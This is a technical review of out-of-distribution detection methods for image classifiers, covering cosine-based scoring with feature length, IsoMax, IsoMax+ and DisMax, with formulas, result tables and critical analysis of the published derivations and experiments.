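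The method did less well on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes. On photographs of other classes, the full method's AUROC was 69.8%, below the baseline's 75.1%. On sketches of the known classes, it was 84.5%, above the baseline's 75.5%. The method was therefore better at detecting a change of style than new kinds of object, though many users would want the opposite.

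### What normalization discards

The cosine is the same for features at (3, 0), (30, 0) and (0.03, 0), which differ only in length. Ignoring the difference between the first two may be an advantage, since the linear layer's confidence grows with length whether or not the input is familiar. Ignoring the length of the third is more worrying, because a very short feature may mean that the image barely activated the patterns the network learned to recognize. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) interprets feature length this way.

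In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (2023), Noh, Jeong and Lee proposed training with cosines but using the feature's length for detection. They start from the same quotient of probabilities as Hsu and colleagues. A cosine logit is also a quotient, with the feature's length in the denominator, so they infer that the length should be proportional to the probability of being ID. This doesn't follow, because two equal fractions can have different denominators, as 2/4 and 3/6 do. The cosine loss also doesn't depend on the feature's length, so minimizing it doesn't directly make the length informative.

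Noh and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their derivation. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary softmax loss, the feature lengths of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped heavily. With the cosine loss, they overlapped very little, and SVHN features were shorter. When Noh and colleagues blended images from the two datasets, the features became shorter as the share of SVHN increased.

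Their OOD score divides the length by a Mahalanobis distance, written MD:

$$\mathrm{COD}(x) = \frac{\|f\|}{\mathrm{MD}(x)} .$$

A Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature is from the nearest class mean, relative to how widely training features spread in each direction. Noh and colleagues compute one for each block of layers and multiply the distances. For the last block, they first normalize the feature to length 1. The distance assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, and they argue that under a cosine loss this is plausible only for normalized features. The last block's distance therefore ignores the feature's length, which is included as a separate factor.

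The score has no weights to tune, but the training loss still has a temperature. Noh and colleagues chose it to maximize classification performance, dividing the cosines by 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and by 0.05 for CIFAR-100, which is the same as multiplying them by 10 and 20. Strictly, this breaks the no-tuning condition, since a new dataset may need another value and testing each candidate requires a training run. The method meets the other conditions fairly well, as it uses no outlier data or input perturbation and they report almost no change in accuracy. They also converted a softmax-trained DenseNet by fine-tuning its last block and classifier for twenty epochs. Detection results were similar, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 94.1%.

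With a DenseNet, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 99.6% for CIFAR-10 and 98.3% for CIFAR-100. Scaled Cosine, which ignores length, averages about 99.1% and 97.4% on the same datasets in its original paper. The comparison is rough because the networks come from different laboratories, and several of the datasets contain artefacts that make detection easier. The results still suggest that ignoring length lowers AUROC by at most about one point on these tests, and some of that difference must come from the Mahalanobis distances.

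Feature length is less useful in networks trained with an ordinary softmax loss. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that this loss pushes both features and logits to become longer. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that OOD features can also be long, which raises their largest logit, and therefore recommends scoring by cosine.

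Length can also distort a distance-based score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that feature length correlated strongly with the Mahalanobis score in three of four large image models. Shrinking OOD features to about half their length made the detector accept all of them as ID, even though the score of Noh and colleagues would treat short features as a sign of OOD inputs. So it may be best to leave length out of the comparison with the classes and to use it as a separate signal if it proves informative for a particular network.

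## IsoMax: logits from distances and a scale removed after training

Macêdo and colleagues designed the Isotropy Maximization loss, or IsoMax, as a direct replacement for the softmax loss. Its output layer compares features with class prototypes by distance instead of angle, so a feature's length matters as well as its direction. A constant multiplies these distances during training but not afterwards.

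### Logits from distances

Each class j has a prototype p_j, a learned vector with as many coordinates as the feature f. The logit is minus the Euclidean distance between them:

$$z_j = -\|f - p_j\| .$$

The nearest prototype has the largest logit, so the network predicts that prototype's class. Gradient descent adjusts the prototypes along with the other weights. The layer has no biases, so it has slightly fewer parameters than the linear layer it replaces.

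It is important that the distance is not squared. Expanding the square gives

$$-\|f - p_j\|^2 = 2\,p_j \cdot f - \|p_j\|^2 - \|f\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a linear layer with weight vector 2p_j and bias −‖p_j‖², the kind of layer IsoMax is meant to replace. Macêdo and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid squared distances. They also found that squared distances made training less stable, and that detection was worse even when training succeeded.

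In the earlier two-class example, suppose the prototypes are at the centres of the training clusters, (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A feature at (3, 0) is at distances 0 and 6, which gives the first class a probability of 0.998. A feature at (3, 50) is at distances 50 and 50.36, so the probability is only 0.59, compared with 0.998 from the linear layer. With squared distances, the logits would differ by 36 and the probability would be almost exactly 1.

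But a feature at (30, 0) is at distances 27 and 33. The difference is again 6, so the probability is again 0.998, even though the feature is far from both clusters. By the triangle inequality, a feature's distances to two prototypes cannot differ by more than the distance between the prototypes. The network is therefore never more confident in a class than at that class's own prototype, whereas a linear layer has no such limit. Confidence can still be high far from the data, because the softmax depends only on the differences between distances.

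### The entropic scale

During training, IsoMax multiplies every distance by the entropic scale E, which is always 10. For an input with true class y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{-E\|f - p_y\|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-E\|f - p_j\|}}, \qquad E = 10 .$$

After training, the scale disappears, and the network computes its probabilities as

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|f - p_k\|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|f - p_j\|}} .$$

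Removing the scale doesn't change which prototype is nearest, so the predicted class stays the same. The network trains at a temperature of 0.1 and runs at a temperature of 1.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a training image's feature is at distance 1 from the correct prototype and distance 2 from the other nine. With the scale, the true class gets probability 0.9996 and the loss is 0.0004, so training changes almost nothing. Without the scale, the same distances give the true class a probability of only 0.23, and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30. A network trained without the scale would need a gap of 10 between the distances, instead of 1, to reach the same loss.

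Macêdo and colleagues call this "the entropy maximization trick", since the final probabilities have high entropy even though training minimizes the cross-entropy.

The scale doesn't obviously let the network represent anything new. Multiplying a distance by 10 gives the same number as making both the feature and the prototype ten times longer, which an ordinary network could usually learn to do. The scale does change the path of training, including how far apart the distances must be before the loss is small and how strongly weight decay limits that separation. The case for the scale therefore depends on what training finds in practice.

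Removing the scale also matters for detection, because it can change how inputs rank. The table shows four invented inputs to a ten-class network.

| Distances to the ten prototypes | Top probability, scale 10 | Entropy, scale 10 | Top probability, scale removed | Entropy, scale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to one, 2 to nine | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.23 | 2.23 |
| 2 to all ten | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
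| 1 to one, 1.05 to another, 2 to eight | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 1.5 to one, 2 to nine | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 2.29 |

The third input could be a photograph of an animal that might be a cat or a dog but is clearly not a ship. The fourth slightly resembles one class and no others. The scaled softmax makes the third look more likely to be OOD than the fourth, because it mostly compares the distances to the two nearest prototypes. Removing the scale reverses this order, which is usually what an OOD detector needs, since doubt between two known classes doesn't suggest that an image belongs to neither.

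### The entropic score

For detection, IsoMax uses the negative entropy of the probabilities, called the entropic score:

$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x) .$$

Higher scores indicate ID inputs. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, so it gives the entropy, although the accompanying text describes the negative entropy.) In the table, the first input scores −2.23 and the second −2.30, so a threshold between them would flag the second. This small difference is enough because a detector uses only the ranking, and its threshold can be as precise as needed.

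Macêdo and colleagues prefer entropy to the maximum probability because entropy uses every output. This matters more when the probabilities are nearly equal. If a feature's distances to the K class prototypes differ only slightly, the entropy is approximately log K minus half the variance of those distances, so it depends on all of them. When one class has nearly all the probability, entropy and maximum probability usually rank inputs similarly.

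Like the probabilities, the entropic score depends only on the differences between an input's distances to the prototypes. An input at distance 20 from every prototype gets the same score as one at distance 2 from every prototype. With two prototypes, an input at distances 21 and 22 gets the same score as one at distances 1 and 2. The score therefore can't detect OOD inputs by how far they lie from every prototype, even though the loss is based on distances.

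OOD features may not lie especially far from the prototypes. When Macêdo and colleagues plotted the distances in a trained IsoMax network, OOD images were about as far from the prototypes as ID images were from the prototype of their own class. The OOD distances clustered together, while an ID image was noticeably nearer to its own prototype than to the others. The entropy was therefore high for both kinds of image but higher for OOD images.

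On their code page, Macêdo and colleagues now recommend a successor, IsoMax+, which uses the distance to the nearest prototype as its score instead of this one.

### Starting the prototypes at zero

Networks normally start training from small random weights. When Macêdo and colleagues initialized the prototypes with two standard random schemes, detection sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. So they set every prototype to the zero vector, which they consider the most natural value for an untrained class representation.

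At first, every feature is equally far from all ten prototypes, so each class has a probability of 0.10 and the entropy is at its maximum. For each image, gradient descent then moves the true class's prototype towards the feature and the others away from it. The earlier layers receive no gradient from the loss at the first step, because moving the feature would change all ten distances equally. They start to learn once the prototypes have separated.

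Prototypes undergo weight decay like any other parameter, so users don't need to change the optimizer. Scaled Cosine, by contrast, exempts its last layer from weight decay.

When Macêdo and colleagues tried the entropic scale with a cosine output layer and with the ordinary linear one, accuracy fell and detection was poor or unstable. They say neither layer allows the zero start. This is true of cosines, because a zero vector has no direction, but a linear layer's weights can start at zero, so its failure needs another explanation.

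### Why the logarithm is computed separately

The IsoMax loss is the logarithm of a probability. Macêdo and colleagues compute the probability first and then its logarithm, because they found that this improved IsoMax's performance. Software libraries normally combine the two steps, which is safer because a very small probability can round to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounding happens once the scaled logits differ by roughly 100, which at a scale of 10 means a difference of about 10 in distance.

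The two procedures are identical in exact arithmetic, so any difference must come from rounding or from how the software handles the calculation. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, Macêdo (2022) says that separate computation better preserves the high entropy present at the start of training. This describes the effect without explaining its cause.

The thesis supports the claim with two DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 for one epoch (a single pass through the training images). With the combined operation, the mean top probability on test images was 0.48 and the accuracy was 49.1%. With separate operations, the figures were 0.17 and 53.3%. Macêdo made the code deterministic and reports keeping everything else the same.

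However, the runs seem to have differed in more than rounding. If a network is well calibrated, its average loss should roughly equal its average entropy when both are computed from the same probabilities. In the combined run, the test loss was 1.38 and the entropy was 1.45. In the separate run, they were 1.49 and 2.26, as expected if the loss included the scale and the reported probabilities did not.

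The combined run's loss seems too low if it also included the scale. The network misclassified half of the test images, and an image with an unscaled probability of 0.48 for the wrong class and 0.20 for the right one would have a scaled loss of about 8.8. Perhaps that run trained without the scale, or its reported probabilities still included it. Either would make the comparison poor evidence about the order of operations. The comparison also covers only one epoch and doesn't measure detection. Anyone reproducing the published results should still follow the original code, which computes the two steps separately.

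### What the scale adds to distances alone

Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets on SVHN with scales of 1, 3 and 10 to separate the effect of the scale from that of the distances. They measured TNR@TPR95 using OOD images from CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

A scale of 1 has no effect, so the earlier gain at that setting comes from distances alone. The probabilities were still almost as confident as with the softmax loss. Raising the scale to 3 increased entropy and improved detection. At 10, entropy was close to its maximum and detection was best on all three datasets. Accuracy hardly changed.

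Macêdo and colleagues tend to attribute better detection to high entropy, but their earlier control experiment, in which they changed the temperature only after training, counts against a simple version of this claim. Training with the scale gave better detection than either temperature they tried. A temperature of 10 makes every prediction less confident, and a temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to adding the scale only after training.

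In the opposite control, the scale was kept at 10 after training. The entropy was then as low as with the softmax loss, and the further gain in detection disappeared. So the scale has to be present during training and removed afterwards. The best explanation is probably that training with the scale arranges the features so that the differences between all ten distances are informative, and removing it lets the score reflect them.

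Results with label smoothing also suggest that high entropy isn't enough. This technique discourages confident predictions by training the network to assign, say, 0.9 to the true class instead of 1, with the remainder spread over the classes. Macêdo and colleagues added it to both losses and averaged the detection results over the OOD datasets. It lowered IsoMax's TNR@TPR95 in all six combinations of network and training set, from 84.1% to 60.3% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its effect with the softmax loss varied, and the same DenseNet improved from 53.3% to 70.7%. They had chosen the amount of smoothing using OOD data, which should have favoured label smoothing.

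### Detection results

In the main experiments, Macêdo and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet from scratch for 300 epochs, with five runs per result. The OOD images from TinyImageNet and LSUN were resized to fit the networks. The table gives the mean TNR@TPR95 for both losses, using the entropic score for each so that only the training loss differs.

| Trained on | OOD images | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, IsoMax | ResNet, softmax | ResNet, IsoMax |
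|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 33.1% | 77.1% | 44.5% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 59.7% | 88.1% | 48.0% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.6% | 94.6% | 53.3% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 24.8% | 23.6% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 23.8% | 49.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.3% | 63.1% | 22.4% | 54.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 94.1% | 67.7% | 92.3% |
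| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 90.1% | 97.2% | 67.3% | 94.6% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 88.4% | 96.8% | 62.5% | 90.9% |

Most of these gains are large, and they come much more from the loss than from the score. For softmax-trained networks, replacing the maximum probability with the entropic score added between 0.4 and 5.6 points. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, changing the score raised the figure from 32.1% to 33.1%, and then changing the loss to IsoMax raised it to 77.1%.

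The exception is CIFAR-100 against SVHN. With the DenseNet, IsoMax flagged 23.6% of the house numbers, compared with 24.8% for the softmax loss. The standard deviations were 0.9 and 0.8, so the difference may be noise, but it shows no sign of a gain. With the ResNet, IsoMax raised the figure by only about two points. Both networks still classified roughly four in five house numbers as belonging to a CIFAR-100 class.

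AUROC, computed from the same scores, improved more clearly, from 81.8% to 88.8% for the DenseNet and from 72.7% to 85.3% for the ResNet. The two measures can differ because the threshold for TNR@TPR95 depends on the 5% of CIFAR-100 images with the lowest scores. The detector misses house numbers that still score above those images, even if they now score below most other CIFAR-100 images. IsoMax therefore improved the ranking, but in this case it would barely help a user who insisted on accepting 95% of ID inputs.

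Other losses did much better on this pair. Scaled Cosine's inventors reported an AUROC of 96.9% with a DenseNet, about eight points above IsoMax. The comparison is rough because the networks come from different laboratories. Scaled Cosine also lost some accuracy on CIFAR-100. Still, the gap suggests that the weak result is due to IsoMax rather than to any unusual difficulty in telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 images.

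IsoMax's advantage doesn't seem to depend on having plenty of training data. Macêdo and colleagues varied the number of training images per class, and IsoMax detected OOD images better than the softmax loss in nearly every case.

### Is the constant of 10 a tuned setting?

Macêdo and colleagues say that IsoMax needs no tuning because the entropic scale is always 10. They justify this value by pointing out that entropy has a maximum, so once the probabilities are nearly uniform, a larger scale can barely raise it further. Anyone can check this with ID images alone, so in principle the choice needs no OOD data.

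The researchers had evidence from OOD data that 10 was a good value for the scale, though. The figure showing how entropy rises with the scale on SVHN also shows how well each scale detected three OOD datasets, and a second figure plots mean AUROC against the scale for several networks and training sets. Some of the datasets in those plots also appear in the main results. The researchers argue that tuning the scale would be impossible because they forbid access to OOD samples, but that rule applies to users and doesn't show how the researchers chose the default.

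This probably gave them little unfair advantage, because there was no narrow peak to find by looking at the test data. Detection improved up to a scale of about 10 and then stayed roughly constant for every combination of network and training set they tried. Making the scale a learned parameter didn't change detection much either.

Macêdo and colleagues speculate that one value of the scale suits both ten classes and a hundred because the scale sits inside an exponential, while the maximum entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. The worked example supports this. With ten classes, a distance gap of 1 gave a loss of 0.0004. With a hundred classes, and all the incorrect ones equally distant, a gap of 1.24 gives the same loss, and the entropy without the scale is 4.59, out of a maximum of 4.61. The scale therefore needs little adjustment as classes are added, at least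 if detection depends mainly on the size of these gaps.

The thesis provides a better test by training networks on new data, TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR. The scale is again 10. For a ResNet with SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 73.8% with the softmax loss and maximum probability to 98.0% with IsoMax and the entropic score. For a DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it rose from 79.6% to 84.2%. IsoMax did better in all nine combinations of three networks and three OOD datasets.

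Macêdo compares the scale to the momentum of 0.9 that people commonly use to train networks without searching for a better value. The comparison seems fair for the small images tested here. Macêdo is claiming that the default works well enough, which is all the no-tuning condition requires. The weak result on CIFAR-100 against SVHN doesn't refute that claim, since Macêdo found no larger scale that raised the mean AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

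## IsoMax+ and DisMax: normalized distances and scores that use every class

With IsoMax, the distance to the nearest prototype works very badly as a score, because OOD features lie about as close to the prototypes as ID features do. Distance would otherwise be a more obvious choice than entropy, since an image that resembles no class should be far from every prototype. Macêdo and Ludermir changed the loss to make the distances informative, and called the result the enhanced IsoMax loss, or IsoMax+. DisMax, short for Distinction Maximization loss, builds on IsoMax+.

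### How IsoMax+ computes distances

IsoMax+ divides the feature f and each prototype p_j by its own length, so that both end up with length 1 (the hats below mark the results). A single learned number a, the distance scale, then multiplies every distance. For an input with true class y,

$$D_j = |a|\,\bigl\|\hat f - \hat p_j\bigr\|, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{-E D_y}}{\sum_j e^{-E D_j}}, \qquad E = 10 .$$

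The entropic scale E disappears after training, as in IsoMax, while a stays.

Macêdo and Ludermir normalize because IsoMax treats short features unequally. When a feature is close to the zero vector, its distance to each prototype is about that prototype's length. If the prototypes have similar lengths, the distances are nearly equal, the entropy is high, and IsoMax tends to flag the image. Macêdo and Ludermir call this bias unjustified and make the same objection about classes with short prototypes. But a short feature may be a real sign that the network recognized little in the image. Noh and colleagues built a successful score on that idea, so the case for normalization has to come from experiments.

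In the earlier two-class example, normalization turns the prototypes (3, 0) and (−3, 0) into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The feature (3, 50) becomes roughly (0.06, 1.00), which is 1.37 from the nearest prototype, so a distance threshold can easily flag it. The feature (30, 0) becomes (1, 0), the same as the first prototype, so IsoMax+ gives it the same score as (3, 0).

Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Macêdo and Ludermir consider this limit unreasonable and added the distance scale, a, to lift it. The limit has little effect when a feature is close to its prototype, because E already multiplies the distances by 10. With ten evenly spread prototypes and a = 1, a feature exactly on its own prototype is 1.49 from each of the others, and its loss is about 0.000003. The distance scale helps more when features are only roughly aligned with their prototypes. If a feature is 0.3 closer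 to the right prototype than to the other nine, the true class has a probability of 0.69 with a = 1 and 0.999 with a = 3.

The prototypes can no longer start at zero, since a zero vector has no direction. IsoMax+ instead draws their coordinates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Macêdo and colleagues had found random initialization unreliable with IsoMax, but that problem seems specific to unnormalized prototypes.

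Unlike Scaled Cosine, IsoMax+ keeps weight decay on its output layer. This may be harmless because a prototype with 512 random coordinates starts with a length of about 23, so weight decay would have to shrink it a lot before its direction became unstable.

### The minimum-distance score

The OOD score is the distance to the nearest prototype:

$$\mathrm{MDS}(x) = \min_j \bigl\|\hat f - \hat p_j\bigr\| .$$

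Here higher scores indicate OOD inputs. The formula omits the distance scale because multiplying every input's distance by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Classifying the image already requires finding the nearest prototype, so the score adds essentially no computation.

Macêdo and Ludermir tried both scores with both losses. The table gives the TNR@TPR95 averaged over SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN.

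| Network | Trained on | IsoMax, entropic score | IsoMax, minimum distance | IsoMax+, entropic score | IsoMax+, minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 0.9% | 89.3% | 94.6% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 46.5% | 6.2% | 63.7% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 0.1% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 22.1% | 1.6% | 22.3% | 43.9% |

The minimum-distance score is the worst choice for IsoMax but the best for IsoMax+. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching from IsoMax to IsoMax+ raised the share of OOD images flagged with this score from 0.9% to 94.6%.

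A result of 0.9% is worse than chance, since a random detector that rejects 5% of ID images also rejects 5% of OOD images. Yet the same scores had an AUROC of 65.5%, which is better than chance. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an even larger discrepancy, with an AUROC of 83.7% and a TNR@TPR95 of 0.1%. This is probably because OOD distances cluster together while a few ID images lie unusually far from every prototype. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then has to be so loose that it also accepts almost every OOD image.

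In Macêdo and Ludermir's distance plots for IsoMax+, ID images lie closer to the prototypes than OOD images do. Changing the loss while keeping the entropic score improved detection by 0.2 to 17.2 points. Switching to the minimum distance as the score then added 5.3 to 21.6 points. Most of the gain for the ResNet therefore came from the new score, though that score works only because of the new loss.

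*Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) applies IsoMax+ to galaxy images with a ResNet-34 and uses the smallest distance as its novelty score, but its printed loss formula leaves out the normalization. The error may be only in the paper, but code that followed the formula would pair the original IsoMax loss with the smallest distance, the one score that fails on it.

### The smallest distance is the largest cosine

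For two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

$$\bigl\|\hat f - \hat p\bigr\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,\hat f \cdot \hat p = 2 - 2\cos\theta, \qquad \bigl\|\hat f - \hat p\bigr\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta} .$$

The distance always falls as the cosine rises, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest cosine. The minimum-distance score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as Scaled Cosine's score, and on a given trained network the two would have the same AUROC and TNR@TPR95. IsoMax+ began as a loss based on distances rather than directions, but after normalization it also compares directions.

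The two methods still train differently. Scaled Cosine uses the cosine as the logit and predicts a separate scale for each image, while IsoMax+ uses the square root above and one scale for all images. The square root changes how strongly training turns a feature towards its prototype. As the angle θ between them changes, the distance changes at a rate of cos(θ/2) and the cosine at a rate of sin θ. These rates are equal at 60 degrees, but at 10 degrees the distance's rate is 0.996 and the cosine's is 0.17. For the same scale and class probabilities, IsoMax+ therefore turns nearly aligned features towards their prototypes much more strongly. This could produce tighter clusters, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

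The results suggest that it matters little for detection. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, IsoMax+ had an AUROC of 96.3%, close to Scaled Cosine's 96.9%. When Macêdo and colleagues later listed both methods with DenseNets and wide ResNets, Scaled Cosine had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons on TinyImageNet and LSUN, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The main advantages of IsoMax+ over Scaled Cosine are that it keeps more accuracy and needs no change to the optimizer.

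### What the fixed constant still contributes

The loss depends on the entropic scale E and the distance scale a only through their product, s = E|a|. A network with E = 10 and a = 2 has the same loss for every input as one with E = 20 and a = 1. Since training adjusts a, the constant E no longer determines how sharply the probabilities respond to distance.

The constant does affect training, because it sets the starting value and effective learning rate of a single number, the product s. The distance scale a starts at 1, so s starts at 10. The gradient for a is 10 times the gradient for s, and each change in a changes s by 10 times as much. So s changes 100 times as fast as it would if the network learned it directly at the same learning rate. Weight decay shrinks a and s by the same fraction at each step, so it is 100 times weaker relative to the gradient.

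Removing the constant after training does not affect the minimum-distance score, because neither scale appears in it. "The entropy maximization trick" therefore plays no role in detection with IsoMax+, at least with the recommended score. Removing the constant changes only the probabilities, and therefore the entropic score and the calibration.

Macêdo and Ludermir nevertheless conclude that the trick works much better than temperature adjustment, because IsoMax+ outperforms ODIN, which adjusts the temperature of a trained softmax network. They correctly point out that a scale present during training affects all the weights, while a temperature applied afterwards affects only the output. But IsoMax+ also differs from ODIN in the geometry of its output layer and in its score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale.

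The closest available evidence is Macêdo's test of a learnable scale in the original IsoMax, which barely changed detection. Training IsoMax+ with E = 1 and initially a = 10 would be a more direct test. The initial loss would be identical, so any difference would have to come from how fast the product of E and a changes.

### Detection results for IsoMax+

Macêdo and Ludermir trained 100-layer DenseNets and 110-layer ResNets, with five runs per result. The softmax and IsoMax columns use the entropic score, and the IsoMax+ columns use the minimum distance. All figures are TNR@TPR95.

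| Trained on | OOD images | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, IsoMax | DenseNet, IsoMax+ | ResNet, softmax | ResNet, IsoMax | ResNet, IsoMax+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.4% | 78.6% | 97.0% | 35.6% | 68.7% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 58.0% | 83.9% | 92.6% | 39.0% | 65.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 64.6% | 90.3% | 94.3% | 46.9% | 80.7% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 21.9% | 29.6% | 78.2% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 41.0% |
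| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 24.0% | 49.3% | 85.5% | 15.6% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.9% | 60.6% | 78.3% | 16.5% | 22.9% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 90.8% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 87.9% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 81.4% | 84.7% | 90.2% |

IsoMax+ came first in all eighteen comparisons. The largest gain was on the pair where IsoMax had done worst, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, though the ResNet still missed 59% of the house-number images. The results depend heavily on the network, since the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 flagged nearly twice as many OOD images as the ResNet.

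The exact figures in the table can change considerably when the experiments are repeated. For the DisMax experiments, Macêdo and colleagues again trained the same kind of DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with IsoMax+, using the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. It flagged 67.1% of SVHN, 71.6% of TinyImageNet and 66.8% of LSUN, 11 to 14 points lower than before, although both sets of figures are averages of five runs. A ten-point difference between methods on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that one is better if they were tested in separate rounds of experiments. The gain over the softmax loss was much larger than ten points in both rounds.

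### DisMax adds a mean that cancels

DisMax keeps the distances D_j of IsoMax+ and adds their average over all K classes to each one. Macêdo and colleagues call the results enhanced logits, or logits+:

$$L_j^{+} = -\bigl(D_j + \bar D\bigr), \qquad \bar D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_k .$$

The DisMax paper argues that training pulls the features of ID images towards the prototypes but doesn't do this for OOD images. The average distance to the prototypes should therefore be smaller for ID images, and a logit that includes it should carry more information.

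But the average is the same for every class of a given image, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{-E(D_y + \bar D)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(D_j + \bar D)}} = \frac{e^{-E\bar D}\,e^{-E D_y}}{e^{-E\bar D}\sum_j e^{-E D_j}} = \frac{e^{-E D_y}}{\sum_j e^{-E D_j}} .$$

The right-hand side is the probability that IsoMax+ computes. Since the two losses are equal for every setting of the weights, their gradients are equal too, and the added mean doesn't affect training. The mean can still be useful in an OOD score, but anyone can compute it from a trained IsoMax+ network.

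Macêdo and colleagues concede that the mean cancels mathematically, but say that including it still changes the numerical results, even with the software in deterministic mode. This is plausible because 32-bit arithmetic has only about seven significant digits, so adding the mean changes how the logits are rounded. These differences can grow during training until two runs end with noticeably different weights.

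The different result doesn't show that the enhanced logits are better, because it could be luck. Deterministic mode makes a run repeatable, which rules out random variation in the hardware, but a change in rounding still acts much like a change in the random starting weights. To support the enhanced logits as a training method, the difference would have to favour them consistently over many sets of starting weights. Preferably, there would also be some reason for the extra rounding to help.

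The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 is a useful test because Macêdo and colleagues trained it without the other change that DisMax makes. With the minimum-distance score, DisMax flagged 88.0% of TinyImageNet, 92.2% of LSUN and 97.5% of SVHN, compared with 86.9%, 91.4% and 96.4% for IsoMax+. Accuracy was 95.1% for both. These gains of about one point are slightly larger than the combined error margins. However, the IsoMax+ code computes the minimum distance from the network's largest output, which in DisMax includes the mean distance. If the same code produced these figures, the score changed along with the loss, and that change could explain the gain without any numerical effect.

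### Training on tiled images

The other change to training does affect what the network learns. DisMax keeps ordinary training images in the first half of each batch and fills the second half with new images. Each new image combines four equal patches from randomly chosen training images, one in each quarter.

The target for a tiled image gives each patch's class a probability of one quarter. If the patches come from a cat, a dog, a ship and a lorry, the target is 0.25 for each of those classes and zero for the rest. If two patches show cats, the target for "cat" is 0.5. For a tiled image with patch classes y_1 to y_4,

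$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[k = y_m] .$$

The loss adds a penalty for the difference between this target Q and the network's probabilities P for the tiled image x̃. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DisMax}} = -\log \frac{e^{E L_y^{+}}}{\sum_j e^{E L_j^{+}}} + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\bigr) .$$

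(The published formula has P and Q in the opposite order. The penalty would then be infinite whenever the network gave any probability to a class missing from the tiled image, so the order shown here is presumably the intended one.)

Macêdo and colleagues call this fractional probability regularization. They say that ordinary training uses only target probabilities of one, so it covers a tiny share of the outputs a network could produce. Macêdo adds that fractional targets push the network towards outputs with higher entropy.

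Suppose the prototypes of the four classes are at right angles to each other. A feature equally close to all four has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so its distance is 1 from each of them and 1.41 from any other prototype at right angles to them. The penalty therefore trains the network on the space between its clusters, where ordinary images produce almost no features.

Tiling resembles CutMix, an earlier technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another. CutMix varies the size of the patch and is applied to only some batches, while DisMax always combines four images in equal parts and uses half of every batch. Macêdo and colleagues say this avoids the longer training and the settings that CutMix requires.

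They also argue that CutMix averages loss values, whereas their penalty acts on probabilities before computing a loss. With the KL divergence in the order above, this distinction disappears:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} \log P(y_m \mid \tilde x) \;-\; H(Q) .$$

The entropy H(Q) depends only on the target, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining term is the average of four ordinary cross-entropy losses, one for each patch, as in CutMix with four images and equal weights. DisMax therefore combines IsoMax+ with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and users could add the same augmentation to other losses.

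The softmax networks in the comparison were trained without tiled images, so DisMax's lead over them reflects both the new output layer and the augmentation. A softmax network trained on the same tiled images would be a fairer baseline for judging the loss.

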